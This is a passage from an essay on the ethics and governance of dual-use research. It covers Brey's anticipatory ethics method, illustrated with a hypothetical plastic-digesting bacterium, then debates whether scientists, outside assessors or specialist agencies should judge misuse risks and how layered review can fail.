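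### Brey's method for early review

Early reviewers also need a way to look for dangers in technology that does not exist yet. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposes examining a technology at three levels: its basic techniques, the products people might make with them, and particular uses of those products. The review then proceeds in steps:

1. Engineers describe the techniques. Existing forecasts and panels of experts suggest likely products and uses.
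2. Reviewers compare these with a checklist of values, including health, the environment, privacy and justice. They turn each value into conditions that they can check.
3. They judge how serious and how likely each problem is, and whether solving it would conflict with other values.
4. If they wish, they use the results to change the design, assign responsibilities or advise policymakers.

Suppose a laboratory proposes a bacterium that digests plastic. The technique itself involves an organism that multiplies on its own and eats a material found in every hospital. Possible products include a sealed tank at a recycling plant and a spray for landfills, which a fishing crew might also use on lost nets. Reviewers concerned with health would ask whether the bacterium could survive outside and reach medical tubing. If it could, they might recommend the tank instead of the spray, with a strain that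 needs a nutrient found only in the tank.

Some problems are visible without any forecast. People knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste however engineers built the reactors. Brey prefers to add forecasts of products and uses because they reveal many more issues. For catastrophic harm, though, the general properties of a technique may be a safer guide than such forecasts. The bacterium is already known to multiply, but the spray and the fishing crew are guesses. Forecasts by experts also had the lowest success rate in Mullins's study.

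Brey admits that any checklist is incomplete and recommends also consulting the ethics literature and the people affected. The method is best at making people consider dangers that somebody could already explain, so it would not have caught the harm from CFCs.

### Who should judge

Koepsell places the duty on scientists. They are the first to uncover a new danger, and they must weigh it before they tell anyone. He would extend the principles that protect research subjects (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) to humanity as a whole. Institutions would mainly teach these principles, and funders could require ethics training in fields such as genetic engineering. Scientists whose recklessness led to harm could face legal penalties. The science academies of more than 60 countries endorsed a similar duty in 2005, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on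 enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Their statement asked scientists always to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work.

Koepsell's own account of past research is evidence against relying on this duty alone. Researchers, he writes, went on abusing human subjects until institutions began to oversee them, and he blames a lack of introspection more than malice. Legal penalties after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent it.

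In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) argue that scientists should share responsibility for those risks, rather than bear it alone, with others who are more likely to reach an unbiased and comprehensive judgment. They argue that the precautionary principle gives scientists little guidance, and that scientists who weigh risks against benefits are prone to mistakes because of their biases and limited knowledge. They also reject the claim that scientists may ignore misuse because science is so valuable.

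The evidence supports their view of scientists. Most of the life scientists in *Unmet Expectations* said they considered biological risks less often than they thought a typical colleague should. Most thought about the risks of releasing information less than once a year, had no formal training in the subject, and said that career pressures encouraged them not to think about it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that no single person, however conscientious, has all the knowledge needed to act. A virologist may know how a virus could become more contagious but not who might want to use it.

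Outside assessors have weaknesses too. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* warns that people's views on whether an experiment is justified may influence their estimates of its risk. An assessor from a security agency gains nothing from a discovery and may be blamed for an accident, so she may be biased toward refusing approval. The remedy is to have people with different interests estimate the risk together before they discuss whether it is worth taking.

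Douglas describes how scientists might leave judgments about misuse to a specialist agency, much as lawyers argue for their clients and leave fairness to the legal system. The agency could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise and assess whole classes of research at once. A scientist would only have to predict what her work might reveal and decide whether to trust the agency's advice. But if the agency doesn't exist or doesn't do its job, she still has to judge misuse herself.

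*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) argues that few if any of those responsible are doing their part, and that much current dual-use research may therefore be unethical. It cites evidence that many researchers are unaware of the issue, few journals have guidance or experienced editors, and few universities have suitable committees. Only a few governments have policies. The paper appeared in January, six months before the new American policy. That policy addresses some of these complaints for federally funded biology, but not for other countries or most private work.

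The paper concedes that there is little research on how well each group is prepared. It treats proposals for reform as an admission that present risks are unacceptable, but people can also want to improve a system that is good enough. It also overstates the case in claiming that a single failure undermines the whole system, since the other layers can still catch what one misses. If three independent reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous projects, only 6.4% get past all three. If one reviewer catches nothing, 16% get past the other two, so the system still stops 84%.

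But the layers are seldom independent. If the university and the funder examine only projects that the researcher has flagged, they will miss any danger she overlooks. With the same figures, 40% of dangerous projects would be missed no matter how many committees there were. Outside assessors therefore need the power to examine projects that nobody has flagged, as the new American policy allows. Researchers must also be able to report a worry without seeming to admit wrongdoing, because they are often the only people who know enough to speak up early. Williams-Jones warns that using "dual use" as a moral accusation can create a culture of silence.
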